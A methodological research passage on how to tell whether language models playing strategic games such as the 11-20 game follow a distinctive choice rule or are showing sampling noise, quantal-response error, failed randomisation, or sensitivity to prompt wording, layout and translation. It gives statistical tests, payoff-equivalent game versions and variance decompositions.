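For level 6 and payoff dominance with 10 per cent errors, this measure is 0 bits in the original six-by-six matrix and about 4.8 bits in the changed one. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, used a measure of this kind to set the payoffs in a short bargaining-like game. They also asked experts to recommend a design. The most common suggestion among the 55 who replied in full was the highest possible prize, which would have cost more and revealed less than the design they had calculated to be best. When they ran five versions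 with people, the best-fitting of the three original models depended on the version. A fourth model that they added later fitted better than any of them, so choosing games well can't make up for leaving a rule off the list.

To test the Endpoint rule, the researcher first writes every rival rule as a procedure that gives a definite answer in any game, specifying where it starts and how it breaks ties. The researcher can then compute each rule's answers for many variants of the game and keep a set of variants on which no known rival gives the same series of answers as the Endpoint rule. Variants in which the best and second-best choices have almost the same payoff are poor tests, because a small error looks like a different rule.

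Three versions of the 11-20 game already do much to separate the rival rules. Besides the original, one version raises the bonus from 20 to 30, which extends the equilibrium range down to 13. Another allows requests from 1 to 24 but pays nothing for those above 20, which leaves the original equilibrium unchanged. In all three, level-k reasoning starts from a level-0 request of 20.

| Rule | Original | Bonus of 30 | Range of 1-24 |
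|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 or maximin | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 19, 18, 17 | 19, 18, 17 | 19, 18, 17 |
| Level 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Level 9 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Lowest allowed number | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Highest allowed number | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Lowest number in the equilibrium range | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Middle of the allowed range | 15 or 16 | 15 or 16 | 12 or 13 |

Level 0 and maximin still predict the same choices, but both are known rules, so this doesn't affect a claim of novelty. A more serious problem is that a model may avoid 24 because it pays nothing, and choose the highest number that does pay, which is 20 in every version. This form of the Endpoint rule predicts the same choices as maximin here, so it can't count as new. The lower ends of the allowed range (11, 11, 1) and the equilibrium range (15, 13, 15) are better tests, because no rule that people are known to use predicts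 either set of choices.

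## Separating a rule from sampling noise

A model may give different answers across runs, even in games where every rule predicts a different choice. Suppose its answer is 11 in 70 of 100 runs. The 70 may come from a rule, but a researcher still has to find out whether the other 30 are slips, chance or signs of a different rule.

### Three sources of variation

Researchers use "noise" for three different things. The most familiar is the error from drawing each answer at random, which always shrinks with more runs. If a model's true probability of asking for 11 is 70 per cent, the share of runs in which it asks for 11 will typically miss that figure by about 4.6 percentage points in 100 runs and about 2 in 500.

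Answers can also vary when the experimenter sets the temperature to 0, which removes the random draw. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change this order. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reasoning may then differ. Providers may also update a model without notice. Foster notes that commercial providers don't disclose all their sampling settings, and ran three open-weight models on local hardware to control the temperature directly. Repeating one prompt at a temperature of 0 on several days shows how large this variation is.

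The third kind of noise is error in applying a rule. A model that undercuts its opponent by one may miscount and undercut by two. More runs don't make such errors less frequent, so if the model slips in a fifth of runs, the share of answers that fit the rule settles at 80 per cent. The slips may not be random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop one step early in Zhang and Sarkar's games, and an analyst who treated those answers as random would miss the pattern.

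### One prompt, a hundred runs

Running one prompt a hundred times measures a single item a hundred times. It shows precisely how the model responds to that prompt but little about how it would respond to others, just as asking a student the same exam question a hundred times shows little about how the student would do on the whole exam.

Some of Foster's data show how much this matters. Foster used an uneven version of matching pennies in which one of the row player's prizes was eight times the base prize. In equilibrium, the column player chooses Left 12.5 per cent of the time. Foster ran 12 versions of the prompt 40 times each, varying only the letters naming the actions and their order. The table shows how often Gemma 4 chose Left when it had to answer without reasoning and the base prize was $100.

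| Letter for Left | Listed first (per cent) | Listed second (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| J | 75 | 12.5 |
| F | 2.5 | 10 |
| K | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Q | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| W | 37.5 | 97.5 |
| Z | 20 | 7.5 |

The average is 39.8 per cent. Replies to the same prompt resemble one another far more than replies to different prompts. If we therefore treat the 12 versions as the sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 65 per cent, with an even split well within it and the equilibrium share only just outside. Treating the 480 replies as independent narrows the interval to about 35 to 44 per cent, which seems to rule out both. For estimating the average over possible prompts, the 480 replies give about as much information as 18 independent ones.

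Statisticians call the second approach clustering the errors by prompt. With only 12 clusters, the usual formulas tend to give intervals that are too narrow, so Foster used a wild cluster bootstrap for the main estimates. This method generates many artificial data sets in which the true effect is zero, multiplying all the errors from one prompt by the same random weight. It then counts how often an effect at least as large as the observed one appears in them.

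Foster also calculated that a test with 1,440 replies would detect a departure of five percentage points from an even split about 88 per cent of the time. Foster treated the replies as independent, so the figure holds for the prompts in the experiment but is too high for prompts in general.

A claim about games in general also needs clustering by game, because all versions of one game share its payoffs. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli collected 500 traces per model in the 11-20 game, but by this standard those traces are a precise measurement of only one game.

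### What chance can do in the 11-20 game

Sampling error still matters within a single game because it determines how far from equilibrium a perfect equilibrium player would appear to be. The equilibrium probabilities for 15 to 20 are 25, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent.

The total variation distance between the observed shares q and the equilibrium probabilities p is

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |q(x) - p(x)|$$

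A player who mixes perfectly won't score 0, because a hundred draws rarely contain exactly 25 requests for 15, 25 for 16 and so on. With n independent draws, the expected distance is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(x)\,(1-p(x))}{\pi n}}$$

This is about 0.085 for 100 draws and 0.04 for 500. The table compares these figures with other kinds of play.

| Player | Distance from equilibrium |
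|---|---|
| Perfect mixing, 500 runs | about 0.04 |
| Perfect mixing, 100 runs | about 0.085 |
| Arad and Rubinstein's students | 0.43 |
| Uniformly random choice from 11 to 20 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 against an expert | 0.50 |
| Always 15 | 0.75 |
| Always 20 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, against an expert | 0.96 |
| Always 11 | 1.00 |

R1 came closest to equilibrium among the eight models in the 2025 study. Even so, a player mixing perfectly would have less than a one in 100 trillion chance of scoring 0.50 or more in 100 independent runs. We can therefore reject equilibrium mixing for all eight.

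R1's distance from equilibrium doesn't establish that it follows a rule. A player who picks numbers at random is almost as far from equilibrium as R1, and so are the students, most of whom were undercutting by one to three steps. The distance measures how far a model's play is from one theory's prediction, and play can differ from that prediction in many ways.

### Errors that ignore payoffs and errors that follow them

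The next possibility is that the model follows a known rule with errors. In the simplest error model, a player follows the rule most of the time but trembles with probability ε, picking one of the J actions at random. The probability of action i is then

$$P(i) = \begin{cases} 1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/J & \text{if the rule picks } i \\ \varepsilon/J & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Trembles are spread evenly across the options, so they can't produce a cluster on a number the rule doesn't pick. In the 11-20 game, even a 50 per cent error rate would give each of those numbers only 5 per cent of the requests.

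Quantal response assumes instead that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual logit form, an action with expected payoff u_i has the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}$$

The precision λ measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. When λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player gets closer to always choosing a best response. Against an equilibrium opponent, every request from 15 to 20 pays 20 shekels on average, 14 pays 19, and 11 pays 11. The predicted shares are as follows.

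| λ (per shekel) | 11 (per cent) | 14 (per cent) | Each number from 15 to 20 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 5.8 | 15.7 |

The number 11 does not become common at any level of precision. The six numbers in the equilibrium range are always equally likely, so payoff-sensitive noise doesn't explain a cluster on 15 either, at least against this opponent.

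Other beliefs about the opponent can explain high requests. If a player expects a random opponent and λ is 0.5, about 32 per cent of requests are for 19, about 19 per cent each are for 18 and 20, and 0.6 per cent are for 11. Asking for 11 earns 11 plus 20 times the probability that the opponent asks for 12. This is at least as good as asking for 20 only if the player thinks that probability is 0.45 or more, and no student in Tel Aviv asked for 12.

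Nor can such a belief be correct if both players choose in the same noisy way. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make payoff-sensitive errors but have correct beliefs about how often others make them. Suppose that both players asked for 11 at least as often as for 20. If better actions are always more common, 11 would have to pay at least 20, so the share of 12 would be at least 45 per cent. Now consider the share of 13:

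- If it is below 40 per cent, 12 pays less than 20, so requests for 20 are more common than requests for 12. The shares of 11, 12 and 20 then add up to more than 135 per cent.
- If it is 40 per cent or more, at most 15 per cent is left for 14. Asking for 13 then pays at most 16, so 20 must be more common than 13. The shares of 12, 13 and 20 then add up to more than 125 per cent.

Both cases are impossible, so 11 must be rarer than 20. A model that mostly asks for 11 isn't playing a noisy equilibrium of this kind.

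In some games, though, a noise model can also predict choices near an endpoint. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount and both receive the lower claim, with a small reward added for the lower claimant and a small penalty deducted from the other. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) note in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, for some payoffs, the Nash equilibrium is at the low end of the range while the logit equilibrium puts almost all choices at the high end. A researcher who sees a model choose the highest number in this game should fit the noise model before inferring an Endpoint rule.

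### The objection that quantal response fits anything

The argument about 11 assumed that players choose better actions more often. Without assumptions like this, quantal response rules out almost no behavior. In the general form of the model, a player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The errors average zero, but their distributions can have many shapes.

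Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that this general form can match any pattern of play in any finite game, as long as every action has positive probability. This holds even if the errors must be independent across actions, or must all have the same distribution. The logit formula requires both. Without further restrictions, a good fit in one game is therefore uninformative, no matter how often the players repeat the game.

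Random errors in payoffs can make a player ask for 11 in 90 per cent of runs against an equilibrium opponent. In a construction like one by Goeree and colleagues, the payoff from asking for 11 has an error of +10 shekels with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1, and the other payoffs have no error. The error averages zero, since 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90. But in 90 per cent of runs, asking for 11 appears to pay 21 shekels, more than any alternative, so this "noise" is just the Endpoint rule under another name.

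Goeree and colleagues answered the objection by restricting how choice probabilities may depend on payoffs. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, four conditions hold:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- Small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in the probabilities.
- If the expected payoff of one action rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
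- Actions with higher expected payoffs are more common than those with lower ones.

The last condition rules out the rigged error above. A researcher can check this condition in a single game if the prompt states how the opponent plays, because the opponent's strategy determines each action's expected payoff.

The third condition needs more than one game. Haile and colleagues consider comparisons across games the most promising way to test quantal response, provided that the errors have the same distribution in each game. For the Endpoint rule, the prompt could specify that a fair ten-sided die picks the opponent's number, so that asking for 11 pays 13 shekels on average and asking for 19 pays 21. Two other versions could add 4 and 8 shekels to the payment for 11. With λ at 0.5, quantal response predicts that the share of 11 rises from 0.6 per cent with no bonus to 4 per cent with the smaller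 bonus and 24 per cent with the larger. A model that chooses the lowest number regardless of payoffs would choose 11 often in all three versions. The bonus may itself draw attention to 11, so other runs should add the same amounts to the payment for 12 instead.

Keeping λ fixed across games is demanding, and many analysts estimate it separately for each game. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues fitted a quantal response model with levels of reasoning to models including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. They ran each model 30 times in each of 13 games and estimated both its average depth of reasoning and its precision. This joint estimate is useful because a shallow reasoner and a careless one can make the same choices. But in a game with two actions per player, the data contain at most one independent choice share for each role, and two parameters can fit a wide range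 of values for two shares.

The estimated depths are correspondingly unstable. The estimate for o1 was 4.7 in one competitive game and 0.14 in a social dilemma. Five models have a depth of 4.225 or 4.226 in at least one game, and the fit may produce these values when a model gives the same answer every time. Jia and colleagues compare each fit with that of a uniformly random player, but a better fit than that baseline shows only that the choices aren't random.

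*Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses the precision, λ, as its measure of ability. It estimates λ for language models in four games and compares the estimates with a human range of 1.0 to 2.5. Such comparisons require the same payoff units, because expressing payoffs in hundredths of a shekel instead of shekels divides λ by 100 without changing any choice. A low λ is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model chooses noisily or that it consistently follows a rule unrelated to payoffs.

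### When a cluster is a failure to randomise

None of these error models explains a cluster on 15, but a failed attempt to randomise could, and the cause may have nothing to do with games. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compares models trained only to continue text with versions trained further to follow instructions and human preferences. The further training made the models less random, and in games that require randomising between moves, it made them easier for a deterministic opponent to exploit. Low entropy (answers concentrated on a few options) can therefore be a side effect of training.

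Early experiments had the same problem. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) tested two small open models on matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. According to Foster's summary, the models could state the equilibrium but failed to play it.

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated deciding to randomise from generating random choices. In the game, two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both pick an unused horse and the faster one wins a point. Picking uniformly at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. The software suggested a random horse to each model in every round, so a model that wanted to randomise only had to accept.

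Yang then tested whether models accepted the suggestions more often than chance would predict. With n horses left, a model that ignores the suggestion matches it with probability 1/n. For a model that tends to accept it, Yang assumed a probability of 1 − 0.4(n − 1)/n. With seven horses, these probabilities are 14 and 66 per cent, so each match multiplies the odds that the model tends to accept suggestions rather than ignore them by 4.6, and each mismatch multiplies those odds by 0.4. The weaker models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the suggestions, even when the prompt said that random play was an equilibrium. The stronger ones, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, accepted more of them after that hint. Against weak opponents, the stronger models sensibly went back to deliberate choices and exploited those opponents' habits. The test can't detect a model that randomises in its own way, because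 such a model's choices would match the suggestions no more often than chance.

Foster tested both abilities on newer models. In the task with no opponent, the prompt prescribed one of nine probabilities, from 1 to 99 per cent. The table shows the average gap between the prescribed probability and the actual share. It also shows how often the models used a random number generator in the matching pennies game when the row player's largest prize was four or eight times the base prize.

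| Model | Average gap without generator (percentage points) | Average gap with generator (percentage points) | Use of generator in the game (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly all decisions |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38 (largest prize only) |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94 |

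Even perfect randomising would leave a gap of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the other three, which answered more often. All six therefore carried out a prescribed mix about as well as possible when they had the generator. In the game, Gemma 4 rarely chose to use the generator, so its problem there was in deciding to mix. The exception was when the prize was only twice the base, where it used the generator in 98 per cent of decisions.

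Even with reasoning on, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely action in all 3,840 of their replies when the prescribed probabilities were unequal. The models failed differently when they were shown their earlier choices. Told to choose evenly over ten decisions, Gemma 4 chose each action exactly five times in all 48 sequences. Independent coin flips would do this in about 12 of the 48. An opponent who kept count could therefore have predicted Gemma 4's last choice every time.

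Foster also read a sample of the models' replies from the game. All 16 replies from Gemma 4 contained a calculation of the equilibrium mix, followed by an argument for a single action. Choosing one action isn't necessarily an error, because the prompt described a one-time decision and every action in the mix has the same expected payoff against an equilibrium opponent.

These results suggest three controls for a model that keeps answering 15 in the 11-20 game. The first is to ask the model for a number from 11 to 20 without describing a game. If it still answers 15, the number is probably a habit. The second is to give the model the equilibrium probabilities and ask it to follow them, which tests whether it can randomize in those proportions. The third is to have the model play the game with access to a random number generator. A model that passes the second control but ignores the generator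 and answers 15 is much more likely to be using a tie-breaking rule.

### Predicting choices in new games

A proposed rule has to predict choices that the researcher didn't use to find it. Setting aside half of the runs of one prompt is too weak a test, because if the model answers 15 in every run, the rule "always say 15" will predict the other half perfectly. The researcher should instead set aside whole games, write down the rule's prediction for each, and only then run the model on them.

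The score also needs a benchmark, since no rule can predict a random draw perfectly. Economists use a measure called completeness, the share of the predictable variation that a theory explains:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{rule}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

A rule's completeness is the amount it reduces prediction error from a naive baseline, divided by the amount the best possible predictor reduces it. Suppose that in new games with ten options, random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time and the Endpoint rule is right 60 per cent of the time. If the best possible predictor would be right 62 per cent of the time, the rule's completeness is 50/52, or 96 per cent, and nearly all its misses are noise. If the best possible predictor would be right 90 per cent of the time, completeness is 50/80, or 63 per cent, and the model is doing something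 systematic that the rule misses.

The best possible error is hard to estimate for people, because a person can't play the same game a hundred times as if each were the first. For a model, the researcher can estimate it by repeating each prompt, finding the most common answer in one half of the runs, and counting how often that answer occurs in the other half. Using the same runs for both steps would overstate how predictable the answers are. Foster split the replies in the same way when measuring how exploitable the models were, using one half to select the opponent's best action and the other half to measure its earnings. Even when the models had the generator, the opponent's gains over its equilibrium payoff were about 4 to 14 per cent against four of the six models, and statistically indistinguishable from zero against Haiku and Luna.

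### Trying many rules

A researcher who tries enough rules will find one that fits by chance. Suppose a model plays 20 games with ten options each, and its usual answer in each game follows no rule. A given candidate rule has a 4.3 per cent chance of matching at least 5 of the 20 answers, which would pass the conventional 5 per cent significance test. If the researcher tries 20 independent candidate rules (such as lowest number, highest number, middle or first in the list), the chance that at least one passes is about 59 per cent.

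The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of candidates. Each must then pass at 0.25 per cent, which here means matching 7 answers instead of 5. The count has to include rules that the researcher tried and dropped. The count is easy to get wrong when the candidates come from reading the model's answers, so it helps to report when each one was added. Foster, for example, reports that the keyword rules and reading categories were developed after a look at the replies. Another remedy is to pick the best rule and test it once on fresh games.

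These considerations also determine how many games an experiment needs. Let G be the number of games, m the runs per game, σ_b the spread of the true endpoint share between games and σ_w the spread of single choices within a game. The standard error of the average share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Gm}}$$

Suppose the model chooses an endpoint half the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between games (σ_b) and 0.4 between runs of the same game (σ_w). The researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points from a benchmark. With 10 runs per game, this takes 37 games, or 370 runs. With 100 runs per game, it still takes 32 games, or 3,200 runs. If the researcher tests 20 candidate rules and corrects for multiple comparisons, 71 games are needed at 10 runs per game.

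## Separating a rule from reactions to wording and layout

A pattern that holds over many games and runs may still come from the text of the prompt. If a model chooses 11 because that number appears first in the prompt, it may do so in every run. A researcher can check for this by changing the text while keeping the payoffs the same. If the model is following a rule about payoffs, it must choose the same action after every such change, even if the action has a new name.

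### What counts as the same game

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define payoff-equivalent versions formally. Write a two-player game as G = (A₁, A₂, u₁, u₂), where A_i is the set of player i's actions and u_i gives that player's payoff for each pair of actions. A version f is payoff-equivalent to G if some one-to-one renaming ℓ_i of each player's actions satisfies

$$u_i^f(\ell_1(a_1), \ell_2(a_2)) = u_i(a_1, a_2)$$

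for both players and every pair of actions.

For example, the 11-20 game has a payoff-equivalent version with the numbers reversed. A player who names n receives 31 − n shekels, plus another 20 if n is exactly one more than the other player's number. The renaming is ℓ(a) = 31 − a, so naming 12 is the same as asking for 19 in the original. Naming 12 pays 19 shekels, or 39 if the other player names 11.

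To measure how much a model's play changes between versions, they use a robustness score:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\max D_{JS}}{\log 2}$$

D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and log 2 if they have no actions in common. The score uses the maximum over all pairs of versions, so adding versions can lower the score but never raise it. Sampling noise also lowers it slightly, even for a model that ignores the wording.

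### What each change can expose

| Change | What a shift in play may point to |
|---|---|
| Renaming the actions | A preference for certain letters or words |
| Reordering rows, columns or options | A preference for a position |
| Swapping the players' roles | A misread table, or a habit of choosing certain rows |
| Adding a constant to all payoffs | A reaction to large numbers, or an attitude to risk |
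| Multiplying all payoffs | The same, or fewer errors at higher stakes |
| Changing the story | Social associations, or a new belief about the opponent |
| Translating the prompt | Habits specific to a language, or an inexact translation |
| Displaying past rounds differently | Trouble reading the record |

Tests have to vary the rows' names and positions separately. In the six-by-six matrix from the 2025 study, row A always comes first, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the top row. Rotating the rows through the six positions, and the letters through the rows, gives 36 versions in which each row appears once with every combination of letter and position. Gemma 4's replies in Foster's matching pennies runs showed that letters alone can matter a great deal.

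The researcher swaps the players' roles without changing the decision by transposing the payoff table, so that the model chooses among columns instead of rows and each column has the payoffs of the matching row. The formal definition then has to allow the two players to swap roles.

Adding a constant to the payoffs or multiplying them by one falls outside the definition, because the new payoffs no longer equal the originals. If every payoff u becomes αu + β, with α above zero, the best responses, equilibria, maximin choices and level-k choices stay the same, but noisy play may change. In the logit formula, multiplying payoffs by α has the same effect as multiplying the precision λ by α, so a player who follows payoffs with errors should make fewer errors when α is above 1. A shift in choices after scaling, like the one in the earlier study of five commercial models, is therefore weaker evidence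 of a reaction to text than a shift after renaming.

### Changing the story

Changing the story around a game doesn't change the payoffs, but it can change what a player expects the opponent to do. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues took figures for four games from the charts of Lorè and Heydari's experiment. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of runs in which the model cooperated when the story was a business meeting, and the second is the percentage when it was a conversation between friends.

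| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 / 32 | 0 / 99 | 3 / 91 |
| Snowdrift | 13 / 34 | 0 / 99 | 14 / 93 |
| Stag hunt | 17 / 34 | 82 / 100 | 57 / 100 |
| Prisoner's delight | 19 / 43 | 100 / 100 | 86 / 100 |

In the stag hunt, a player earns 10 if both cooperate, 2 for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting alone and 3 if both defect. Cooperating earns more on average if the chance that the other player cooperates is above one in six. A friend seems more likely to cooperate than a business rival, so the extra cooperation in this game may be a sensible response.

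Snowdrift reverses the condition. A player earns 5 if both cooperate, 3 for cooperating alone, 10 for defecting alone and 2 if both defect, so cooperating is better only if the other player's probability of cooperating is below one in six. More trust in a friend should lead to less cooperation, but GPT-4's cooperation rate rose from 0 to 99 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better choice in a single round whatever a player believes about the opponent. These two games are therefore the best evidence that the models reacted to the story itself, perhaps by giving weight to the friend's payoff.

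The friends story raised cooperation by 44 percentage points on average, and the average robustness score was 0.69. The paper's headline figures, 31 points and 0.78, come from a stress test in which the researchers reduced the effects by 30 per cent. A model whose choices depend little on the story can still play badly. GPT-3.5 had the best robustness score of the three models, but it cooperated in fewer than half of its runs in prisoner's delight, where cooperation is dominant.

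### Changing the layout

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* that layout can matter as much as a story. They had four newer models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. The prompt briefly described the player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, and the researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. In other runs, they changed the game's framing (neutral, moral or risk-based) or the display of past rounds (a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics).

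The table shows the largest gap in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, when a model played against a copy of itself.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Display of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

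When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, it cooperated in 98 per cent of rounds with the paragraph and 23 per cent with the bullet list. But two copies react to each other, and one defection can provoke another. Against four fixed programs, the same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average, which is a better measure of how the format affects an individual player's decisions.

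*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on this experiment, reports a more extreme case. Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the paragraph. This is the largest possible gap, because cooperating against this program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. The model must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph.

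The earlier paper also put the effect of persona format on DeepSeek at about 1 point, because it compared only the two formats with the largest effect on GPT-5.2. The largest gap across all three formats is 7.7 points, so a test with two versions can miss a reaction to format. The software also counted an answer as a defection if the answer was still unreadable after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would appear to reduce cooperation.

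Ye and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes are relevant to a claim. For a claim about cooperation, they treat the framing of the game as relevant, so if the model reacts to the framing, the claim is limited to certain framings. They treat the persona's format as irrelevant, so if the model reacts to the format, the result depends on how the researcher happened to write the prompt. For the Endpoint rule, the order of the options and the names of the actions are also irrelevant if the claim is about strategy.

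A non-significant difference between two versions of a prompt doesn't establish that a model is robust to wording or layout. Suppose a model picks an endpoint in 70 of 100 runs with each version. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 13 percentage points in either direction. With 500 runs per version at the same rate, it extends about 6 points, which rules out an effect of 10 points between these two versions.

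### Translations and misread rules in the 11-20 game

Gao and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, June 2025) also gave the 11-20 game to models in Chinese, Spanish and German. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English, while GPT-3.5 shifted towards intermediate depths. Telling the models to act as a rational player or as a human also changed their answers, especially GPT-3.5's.

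Some of the differences between languages may come from the translations. The English prompt asks what amount the player would request, but the German one ends by asking how much money the player wants, which encourages the answer 20. A second translator could catch this by translating each version back into English.

Rewording can also reveal whether a model has misunderstood the rules. Gao and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes explained a request for 20 by claiming that the bonus goes to the player who asks for one shekel more. If that were the rule, both players asking for 20 would be an equilibrium. A model that seems to follow the Endpoint rule may therefore be playing correctly under rules it has misread. If adding a worked example of the bonus makes requests for 20 much rarer, misreading is a likely cause.

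Researchers should also run all versions in the same period. Given the same English prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet almost always asked for 20 in April 2024 (19.99 on average) and almost always asked for 19 in October (19.03 on average). A researcher who ran the English version in April and the Chinese one in October could have mistaken this change for an effect of translation.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

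A variance decomposition puts these influences on one scale. Code each choice as 1 if the model cooperates, or picks an endpoint, and as 0 otherwise. If the experiment has the same number of runs for every combination of model, game and wording, the total variance splits into

$$V = V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{game}} + V_{\text{wording}} + V_{\text{combinations}} + V_{\text{runs}}$$

The last two terms make up the residual. V_combinations covers effects that appear only for some combinations, such as a story that affects GPT-4 in one game but not in another. V_runs is the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

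For example, the average cooperation rate is 33.3 per cent with the business story, 77.1 per cent with the friends story and 55.2 per cent overall. Each story is 0.219 away from the overall average, so V_wording is 0.219², or 0.048. The total variance is 0.552 × 0.448 = 0.247, so wording accounts for 19 per cent of it. The same calculation for the three models and four games gives the other shares.

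| Source | Variance | Share of total (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.046 | 18 |
| Game | 0.023 | 9 |
| Wording | 0.048 | 19 |
| Combinations | 0.038 | 15 |
| Runs of the same prompt | 0.093 | 38 |

The story therefore explains about twice as much of the variation as the game does, although only the game changes the payoffs. This ratio may not hold for wording in general, because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues chose two stories with a clear contrast. Estimating the usual effect requires a larger set of ordinary rewordings.

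To test whether a particular model follows a rule, the researcher should run the decomposition on that model alone, coding each choice by whether it fits the rule. If the rule is about payoffs, the terms for wording and for combinations of wording and game should both be close to zero. The second term matters because wording can have opposite effects in different games, and these can cancel out in the average.

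### Versions that test the Endpoint rule

In the original 11-20 game, the number a player names is also the payment. A request for 11 is therefore both the lowest number and the smallest guaranteed payment. Four payoff-equivalent versions help to separate these:

- Players choose from 51 to 60 and receive their number minus 40.
- The numbers run in reverse, as in the earlier example.
- The prompt lists the numbers from 11 to 20 in random order.
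- Ten colour names replace the numbers. The prompt lists them in random order, with the payment for each and the opposing colour that triggers the bonus.

| Rule | Original | 51-60 | Reversed | Random order | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest number | 11 | 51 | 11 | 11 | no prediction |
| First option mentioned | 11 | 51 | 11 | first in list | first in list |
| Smallest guaranteed payment | 11 | 51 | 20 | 11 | colour that pays 11 |
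| Smallest payment in the equilibrium range | 15 | 55 | 16 | 15 | colour that pays 15 |
| Habit of answering 15 | 15 | no prediction | 15 | 15 | no prediction |
| Level 1 | 19 | 59 | 12 | 19 | colour that pays 19 |

In the reversed version, 11 guarantees the most money instead of the least, so no single rule about payoffs would lead a model to answer 11 in both versions. A model that does so is choosing by the number or by its position in the prompt, unless it is following different rules in the two versions. The random-order version then shows whether the number or the position matters.

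A model that switches to 20 in the reversed version and picks the colour that pays 11 is following a rule about payments, though a strange one, since it gives up 9 guaranteed shekels. The reversed version also clarifies o3-mini's reason for choosing 15, that it is the lowest number in the equilibrium range. If the rule is about numbers, the model should now answer 11, but if it is about payments, it should answer 16.

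A cluster that disappears only in the colour version is harder to interpret. A rule about numbers no longer applies there, but the game is also more difficult because a player can't count down to find the undercutting choice. The researcher can tell the model which colour the opponent will choose and check whether the model finds the best response. If it often fails, the added difficulty may explain the change, rather than the loss of the numbers.

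Researchers could also let players name a number from 51 to 60 and pay them that amount. This adds 40 shekels to every payoff and leaves the equilibrium probabilities unchanged, but it is not strictly payoff-equivalent, because a player who dislikes risk may be more willing to give up a shekel for a chance of the bonus when 51 shekels are guaranteed.

### Whether a reaction to text is itself a heuristic

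A stable preference for the first option or the lowest number is itself a heuristic, and arguably the kind of non-human heuristic that researchers are looking for. Removing it as a nuisance would discard a real fact about the model. The preference also matters in practice, because anyone who controls the order of the options could influence what the model chooses.

However, a text rule shows how a model chooses from a list or a range, and the model may choose the same way when no game is involved. We can test this with the control that asks for a number, or a colour, without describing a game. If the model shows the same preference there, the rule is weak evidence about strategic reasoning. To support the claim that models have their own way of playing hard games, we need a rule that depends on payoffs or on beliefs about the opponent, and that still holds when the wording changes.

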